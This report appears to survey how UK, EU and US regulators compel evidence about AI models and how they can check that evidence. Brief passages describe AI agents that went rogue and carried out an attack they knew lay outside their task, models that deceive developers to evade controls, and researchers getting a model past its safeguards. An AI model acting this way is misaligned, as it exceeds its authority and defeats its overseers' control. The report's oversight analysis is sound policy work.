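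Ofcom said it had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content, and how X made moderation decisions in response. All of these concern how the company runs its platform. In its updates on the case, Ofcom mentioned binding requests and its own tests, but not remote viewing of a test or a skilled person's report. It had not issued a provisional notice of a breach, the step before a final decision, and planned another update by the end of the year.

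Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, the version on xAI's own website and app, because of limits in the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if it only interacts with one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover all of the chatbot's output. Ofcom kept questioning xAI and considered a separate investigation into age checks for pornography.

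Although Ofcom could not fully investigate SpaceXAI, the company made changes after discussions with the regulator. It blocked images of real people in revealing clothes, stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images on standalone Grok, and restricted sexual conversations with its companion chatbots. The talks produced as visible a result as Ofcom's formal case against X. But SpaceXAI had reasons to cooperate, including the formal case against its own platform and the threat of new legislation.

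Ofcom is now examining chatbots more broadly. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and the companion app Talkie, using accounts for fictional teenagers and adults. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026. In October it did not recommend adding chatbot content to the Act's list of material harmful to children, because new legislation may cover that content, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

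### The CMA and the Information Commissioner

The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, has a stronger testing power over far fewer companies. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it give special status to companies with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. It can require such a company, or one it is investigating for that status, to perform a specified demonstration or test. It can also require the company to change how it treats some or all of its users, to see the effect. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus daily fines.

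In October 2025 the CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search. The decision covered AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and the conversational AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA could therefore require Google to hide the summaries from a random 1% of British users for two weeks and compare how often those users clicked through to news sites. This test would measure the summaries' effect on clicks better than any existing document could. The power would be of little use against a smaller developer with a more dangerous model, because the CMA gives companies this status for their market power.

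The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British privacy law, has wider reach but less power to order experiments. It can issue information notices, which require a company to answer questions, and assessment notices, which let ICO staff enter premises, inspect documents and equipment, interview people and observe how the company processes personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to require a report from an approved expert. The ICO can fine a company that ignores an information or assessment notice up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

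An earlier case shows that the ICO's review of documents can lead to a better risk assessment, though one written by the company itself. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, particularly for children. Snap rewrote the assessment, and in 2024 the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case without a fine.

The ICO opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February 2026. Ofcom said that day that the investigation covers both the development and use of Grok, including whether the companies handled personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. The ICO may therefore be able to use privacy law to obtain training records that Ofcom would have trouble justifying a demand for under the Online Safety Act.

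### Who can order a new test?

The main difference between these laws is whether a regulator can make a company produce a result that does not yet exist.

| Law | Can the regulator order a specified test? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | No express power, but companies must assess risks and pay for yearly audits | Very large platforms and search engines, and their related systems |
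| GDPR (EU) | No express power, but the authority can audit the company | Processing of personal data |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Yes, and Ofcom can watch remotely | Regulated services; many one-to-one chatbots fall outside |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (UK) | Yes, including trials on real users | Companies with special status or under investigation for it |
| Data Protection Act 2018 (UK) | No express power, but the ICO can observe processing and require an expert report | Processing of personal data |

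If the Commission uses the DSA to ask X for its tests of Grok's image filter and X never ran any, X can truthfully reply that it has none. That reply might help prove that X failed to assess the risk, but the Commission still would not know how often the filter fails. Ofcom could order the test and watch it if the filter is part of a service it regulates. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand access and run the test itself.

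## What can the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general compel?

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so federal and state officials investigate AI developers mainly under consumer protection law. The FTC can make a developer produce records, answer questions under oath and send people to testify. It is doubtful whether the FTC can make a developer hand over a model or run a new test.

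The FTC's main consumer law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to the FTC (2025), a practice is deceptive if an important claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test mentions AI. An investigator would therefore typically compare what a developer told the public about a chatbot with what the developer knew about it.

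### Orders for studies

An order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act requires a company to file a written report for a study. The company must supply documents as well as answers, and one of its officials must swear to the report. The agency's commissioners vote on each study. Companies had 45 days to reply in the two most recent studies, on chatbots and on personalised pricing.

A company that finds the questions too broad can ask FTC staff to narrow them. If that fails, it can petition the FTC to limit or cancel the order. The petition is due within 20 days and may not exceed 5,000 words, according to the rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Petitions to limit or quash Commission compulsory process*. The commissioners who approved the order also decide the petition.

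If the company still does not comply, the FTC can send a notice of default and sue in federal court. After a 30-day grace period, the company owes a daily penalty, which was $698 in 2025, or about $255,000 a year. A large developer would hardly notice that amount, but a judge's order to comply is a much greater threat.

The FTC usually publishes a staff report at the end, though *AI companion bots* (2025), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, says this often takes years. The FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The FTC can share such information with federal and state law enforcers, so a state attorney general may see unpublished answers.

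### Why studies go to fewer than ten companies

The Paperwork Reduction Act discourages the FTC from sending 6(b) orders to more than nine companies. A federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must first publish its plan, invite comments and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The FTC avoids these steps by limiting each study to nine companies or fewer. It chose five for its study of AI partnerships and seven for its chatbot study. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that the pricing study went to nine.

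Going above the threshold adds a lot of time. The FTC announced in September 2013 that it wanted to study about 25 firms that buy patents and make money by enforcing them. It got approval in August 2014 and published its report in October 2016. On that timetable, many AI models would be out of date before the FTC sent its first questions.

The limit probably matters little for the most advanced models, since only a few American companies build them. It matters more for companion apps, which are numerous and often come from small firms. The Act exempts civil investigative demands, so the FTC can use them to question more companies when it suspects they have broken the law.

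### Civil investigative demands

The FTC uses civil investigative demands (CIDs) to investigate suspected violations. The commissioners first pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands on a subject, and any one of them can then sign CIDs under it. In November 2023 they passed a ten-year resolution on products that use AI or claim to, so a CID about a chatbot does not need a new resolution.

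Under the U.S. Code, the FTC can send a civil investigative demand (CID) to anyone who may have relevant information, including a developer's customers or outside testers. It can also serve one on a foreign company, although an American court can enforce it only if the court has authority over that company. The FTC must state in the CID what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. It can demand documents, physical objects, written answers, testimony or any combination. Someone who knows the facts must swear that the company has produced everything required.

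A company that receives a civil investigative demand must meet FTC staff within 14 days and bring someone who understands its data systems, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023). The commissioners will normally consider only objections that the company raised in these talks. A petition to narrow the demand pauses the deadline only for the disputed parts, so the company must still answer the rest on time.

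If a company ignores a civil investigative demand (CID), the FTC cannot fine it and has to ask a federal judge to order compliance. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the judge. The FTC's *Process Enforcement* page lists the cases since 2008 in which the agency has gone to court over its demands.

The FTC has a reasonable argument that a civil investigative demand (CID) can cover a model's weights. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations let it require electronic media and other objects for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling", and define electronic information broadly enough to include a file of numbers. A developer could reply that the underlying statute mentions inspecting and copying documents but not testing them. The rules also let the FTC order some companies to open their files to its staff, but not in investigations of unfair or deceptive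 practices. Neither the rules nor the statute mentions access through an API.

A demand for a new experiment would be harder to defend. A company answering questions in a CID swears that it has given all the required information in its "possession, custody, control, or knowledge", which suggests that it only has to supply what it already has or knows. The FTC could probably make a developer count how many conversations triggered a filter in March, because the logs already exist. It would have a weaker case for making the developer put 10,000 new prompts to the model. In the UK, Ofcom can order both new data and new tests.

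### What the FTC asked seven chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* has 23 items, most of them covering the period since January 2022. Several concern revenue, advertising and personal data, and about half concern how the companies tested and monitored their chatbots or what output users received.

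The FTC is most likely to get model-level evidence, meaning evidence about a particular model and its behavior, from the items that require facts about each version. A company must identify the model behind each chatbot, with its dates, and give the system prompts, filters and other settings of the 25 most popular characters in each age group. For every pre-release assessment of possible harm, it must report the version, the release date, the harms found, the measures and thresholds used, and the job title of whoever approved the release. It must also list the safeguards it rejected and explain why. An engineer could use these answers to work out which safeguards were running when a particular teenager received bad advice.

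The FTC asked for these assessments only for the first version of a product and for updates with "materially different or improved" features, capabilities, accuracy or reliability. A company might decide that loosening a filter was not a material change and leave it out.

The companies must also report any research they know of that links their chatbots to harm or to longer use, including experiments that showed different groups of users different versions. Such research can be strong evidence about a product's effects, especially if the company did it for business reasons before any investigation began.

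Other items produce data that the company has already sorted. The FTC asked how often the chatbots produced sexually themed output for each age group, but the answer depends on what each company counts as sexual. For every output that a company had linked to harm, the FTC asked for the date, the user's age group, the type of harm and the company's response, but did not expressly ask for the text of the output. A company that monitored its chatbot badly would have fewer harmful outputs to report and could look safer than a more careful competitor.

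The FTC requested a "representative sample" of outputs, but only on certain subjects, such as the chatbot's abilities, its risks, its use of personal data and its suitability for minors. The company chooses the sample, and the order does not define "representative". Such a sample could reveal that a chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, but it would be much less useful for showing how the chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

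Many of the remaining items yield only a company's own account. The FTC repeatedly told companies to describe a process in detail and produce documents "sufficient to show" it. That phrase largely lets the company choose the documents, so it could send a summary instead of hundreds of raw test transcripts. The FTC was stricter about complaints, demanding every complaint about a long list of subjects, with identifying details removed, and every document about concerns that employees had raised. If these records exist, they may be the most revealing part of the reply, because they were not written for a regulator.

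In the order, the FTC did not ask for weights, access to a model or new tests, so a company that had run no tests had no results to hand over. Companies could also ask FTC staff to narrow any item, so they may have had to supply less than the published order lists.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study. In January 2026, a firm that had represented a bereaved mother in a lawsuit against Character.AI filed a public-records request for the FTC's assessments of the risks to children and its communications with the companies. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* interprets the request as groundwork for future cases. The FTC said the study had no specific law enforcement purpose. To build a case about unfair or deceptive practices, its staff would have to use CIDs.

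### Two earlier inquiries

The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand two years before the chatbot study. The Washington Post published the 20-page document in July 2023. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or harmed people through false statements by ChatGPT. It asked about training data, testing before release, complaints about false statements, and a March 2023 bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Most of the requested evidence could show what OpenAI knew and did, and the test results might also have shown how often its models produced false statements.

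No public lawsuit or settlement has followed the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, and the agency does not appear to have announced closing it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. That review would have covered the OpenAI investigation if it was still open.

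In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for a study of AI partnerships. It was examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC (2025) published the staff report less than a year later, on 17 January 2025. The report described contracts that gave the cloud companies rights to a share of the developers' revenue and committed the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. Staff could establish this by reading contracts, and the report contained little evidence about how any model behaves.

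### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit evaluator METR (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). Reuters traced the investigation to incidents that companies had disclosed since July, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). But Capelouto and Gold wrote that it had begun before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so the FTC may have started with a different concern and widened the investigation later.

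The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC could try to prove deception by comparing the safety claims in a developer's marketing with its incident records. The Hugging Face attack is harder to bring under consumer law because it happened during an internal test and the main model was never on sale.

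On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency would not name them. Anthropic told investors that day that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Testimony under a civil investigative demand (CID) is given in private to the FTC's own investigators, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* had suggested that the FTC might make the companies testify before Congress.

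If the FTC demands testimony from a company instead of a named person, the company must choose someone to speak for it on the subjects the FTC lists, and the answers bind the company. The FTC could use this to get a definite answer about which version of a model caused an incident, whereas an executive questioned personally could say that the engineers would know.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of logs had found the systems following instructions and not acting on their own, Infobae reports. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack at least partly contradicts this, because the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. The FTC would need the instructions and the transcripts to judge between the two accounts. By 4 November it had announced no lawsuit against either company and no date for the testimony.

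METR could be a valuable source for the FTC because it has worked with OpenAI transcripts that it could not publish in full. A private confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse anyone from answering a civil investigative demand (CID), so the FTC could demand any transcripts or notes that METR kept. Developers might respond by sharing less with outside evaluators, or by letting them see sensitive material only on company premises.

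### Demands from state attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and most can issue civil investigative demands (CIDs) or subpoenas without court approval. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sent CIDs to Meta and Character.AI to investigate whether they had misled people, including children, by marketing chatbots as mental health tools. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. Both states can use the records they obtain to check a company's public claims, but neither has published what it received.

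A company that objects to a Texas CID can ask a state judge to narrow it or set it aside, whereas the recipient of an FTC CID has to petition the commissioners. The company challenging the Texas CID can also raise constitutional objections, including a claim that the demand is retaliation for protected speech. A developer that operates nationwide may face demands from several states at once, each with its own questions and deadlines.

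Attorneys general also send joint letters, which compel nothing. A company can ignore one without penalty, but it can't plausibly claim afterward that it wasn't warned. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots' conversations with children, according to DLA Piper. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* describes another letter, in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might break the law.

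A state can also get evidence by suing. Each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other, and a judge settles disputes over what they must produce. Eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety for children on the day the FTC sent its CIDs. The states could ask to have an expert test an old version of ChatGPT under conditions the judge sets. OpenAI could demand the states' own test results, including any in which the chatbot behaved well.

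### Where engineers come in

Lawyers lead most of the FTC's investigations. The chatbot study's lead staff came from the Bureau of Consumer Protection, while the FTC filed its announcement of the partnership report under the Office of Technology. In April 2026, the agency told the Senate that four components carry out its work, and the Office of Technology was not among them (*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). The office can still advise those four, but its engineers depend on the lawyers to involve them.

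Engineers would be most useful before the company has answered anything. For example, at the meeting in the first 14 days, an engineer might learn that a developer stores its filter decisions separately from its conversations. The lawyers could then insist on both sets of records, with matching identification numbers, so that staff can see which filter let a harmful answer through. Without those numbers, the FTC might receive two large sets of records that staff could not match.

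Engineers can also help question witnesses. The FTC's rules allow its staff to attend a hearing, so an engineer could sit beside the lawyer and suggest follow-up questions. However, the U.S. Code's list of people who may stay in the room is shorter and does not mention other staff, so a company's lawyer might object to the engineer's presence.

### Orders to delete a model

Evidence about training data has led the FTC to order companies to delete models. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering money for consumers. A deletion order at least stops a company from keeping a product it built by breaking the law.

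Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, received such an order in 2021. The company had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who for a time could not turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop its face recognition technology. The settlement required the company to delete the face data it had collected without consent, the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

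To draft that order, the FTC needed to know which photos had gone into which models. A large language model is a harder case because its developer may have combined thousands of sources, and deleting the model over one unlawful dataset could waste a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the developer had kept poor records, the FTC might not be able to prove which models used the data. It could try to write an order covering every model that the developer cannot show to be free of the data, but a large developer would be much more likely than Everalbum to challenge such an order in court.

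## How do US authorities get evidence about frontier models without a dedicated regulator?

No US federal agency has a general legal power to inspect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The FTC can demand a developer's records, but only for its consumer protection and competition work. Officials who want to know whether a model can hack a power grid or help build a weapon depend on developers' agreement, and sometimes on pressure. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents, and three bills before Congress would go much further.

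For about a year, the federal government required developers training the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The rule came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order gave officials no right to run their own tests, and CGTN (2026) reports that many experts thought it too weak. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

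### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets access to models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft's agreement covers tests of its models and their safeguards, and joint work on better ways to provoke unexpected behaviour and misuse.

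CAISI's engineers use the models directly before the public does. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that CAISI has no authority to restrict a model that performs badly.

CAISI's place within the government is also insecure. A person familiar with the matter told Axios (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026) that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements soon after posting it, while the White House worked out a new executive order. The final order did not mention CAISI.

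### The June executive order

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could hack. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to those models.

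The access can last up to 30 days. It comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so it may end well before the public release. The order does not define "access", so either an API account or a copy of the weights would fit the wording. It mentions no duty to supply test results, logs or internal documents. A developer that stays out of the framework breaks no rule, because the order expressly authorises no licensing or approval requirement.

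The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the White House has declined to publish it. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction might help explain why the UK's AISI had trouble getting new American models in September.

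The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials can test an open model without permission, but without an agreement they may have to wait for its public release.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes bringing in research centres that already do secure work for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do not depend on developers for funding, and the government would still make the final decision.

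### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

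Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision for being based on no formal testing and no agreed threshold.

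Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. Export controls let the government stop a company from supplying a product, which is different from compelling evidence, but here the government obtained a promise of future information as a condition of letting the product return.

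On 26 June, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it was releasing the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

### Faster access, but no published rules

Conner calls this arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and makes the case more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a company that has just watched a competitor lose its main product for 19 days will hardly feel free to refuse a request. This is partly a guess about OpenAI's motives, but it fits what people at leading AI companies had already told Axios in May, that they were cooperating to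 avoid "more draconian steps".

Pressure gets results quickly. The Commerce Department had new promises from Anthropic in less than three weeks, and OpenAI changed a launch within two weeks of the order to Anthropic. The EU's AI Office has far stronger legal powers but has not yet announced access to any model. When a model might be dangerous on the day of its release, acting a few weeks sooner can matter more than following an orderly procedure.

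Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how long the NSA spent attacking GPT-5.6 or what officials learned. A formal demand at least creates a record of what the agency asked for and why, which a court can later examine. In June, a bipartisan group of House members asked the Commerce Department for the standards, criteria and "evidentiary thresholds" behind the export controls, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration again about its opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

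Secret criteria also leave room for favouritism. Conner imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect while the criteria are secret.

A developer could go to court. Just Security argues that judges would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. But an informal request gives a judge little to strike down, and a company about to launch a model may accept a short delay because a lawsuit would take longer.

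The Atlantic Council objects that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a shutdown. This is probably the most serious objection for anyone who wants good evidence, because a developer that discovers a way around its own safeguards now has a reason not to report it.

The Atlantic Council proposes letting the government act quickly but requiring it to explain its decisions. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria and restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. The government would send Congress its finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This seems reasonable, since officials can put their reasons in writing in less than 19 days.

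### Promises to hire auditors

The White House has since returned to seeking voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). None of the commitments listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* would give the government a copy of the auditors' findings.

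The companies agreed these dates with the administration's AI task force. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the FTC, which is investigating two of the signatories. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter includes considering whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force's first official meeting on 15 October began a 120-day timetable, so its answer is due in about mid-February 2027.

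### What California and New York make developers report

California already imposes such a duty through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model.

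Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Most other laws on AI models concern only what a company releases.

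However, SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably not qualify as a loss of control. OpenAI might have had to report it under a separate category covering models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

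SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) no express power to demand the transcripts behind a summary or to test a model. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and can use general investigative powers to subpoena records. Employees can also take concerns to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation.

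*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The checking is the weaker part of the bargain, and the paper concludes that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

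New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Their reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules, so it may be able to require more detail than California gets, but the Act gives it no express power to test a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law.

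California and New York both use a computing-power threshold to decide which models to cover. Developers can therefore tell in advance whether the law applies, which they can't do with the NSA's classified test. But Tech Policy Press notes that later training can change what a model can do while using too little computing power to take it over the threshold.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who tests the models and how the regulator gets evidence.

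Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies most on reports. The July version, summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would require developers to report incidents to an under secretary at the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, and independent organisations licensed by the under secretary would check the very largest developers. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The July bill counted any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, so it would have covered the Hugging Face attack more clearly than SB 53 does. Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

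Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the regulator strong leverage to obtain evidence, because a developer that withheld its test results might not be allowed to release its model. As with FRONTIER, independent organisations would do the verification.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before release and before companies used them internally. They would therefore test an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and CAISI could hardly enforce such a limit without regular evidence about the developer's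 research.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the regulator | Incident and risk reports (July version) | Developers need approval before release | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Who tests or verifies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |
| Government evaluators inside companies | No | No | Yes |
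| Status in early December 2026 | Revised House bill | Senate bill | House discussion draft |

Jacobs described the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The other two bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, the summer package that included the first FRONTIER Act would have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

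The plainest demand for evidence is in a narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA their most capable models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That clause protects companies from delays by an understaffed reviewer, but it could let a dangerous model through if the review is slow.

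None of these bills is law, and any that has not passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their committee chairs will be able to subpoena developers' records without a new law. Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass a law over Trump's veto.

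## How can a regulator check that the evidence is true?

A developer that answers a legal demand may still supply the wrong version of a model, a test score nobody can reproduce or a log with gaps in it. Some of these faults will be honest mistakes, because a large developer runs many builds at once, but others may be deliberate. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, a technical unit has to combine several weaker checks, so that a false answer must get past all of them.

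### Is it the model that people use?

Engineers can start with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight changes the result completely. If the developer recorded the fingerprint when it released the model, the regulator can compute it again from the file it receives and compare the two to detect a swapped or edited file. But a fingerprint first taken during the inquiry can't show whether the file was changed before then, so the developer needs to have filed one earlier, preferably with someone outside the company.

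A matching fingerprint also doesn't verify the parts of the system outside the file, such as the system prompt. And an honest developer can fail the check, because companies often round a model's weights to save memory, which changes the fingerprint.

Version records cover some of what the fingerprint misses. They list which weights, system prompt and filters ran on which servers and when, and engineers can compare the dates with server logs and the history of code changes. This comparison should reveal when a developer has answered about the wrong build. It may miss a version that the developer tested on only a few users, and it depends on records the developer wrote.

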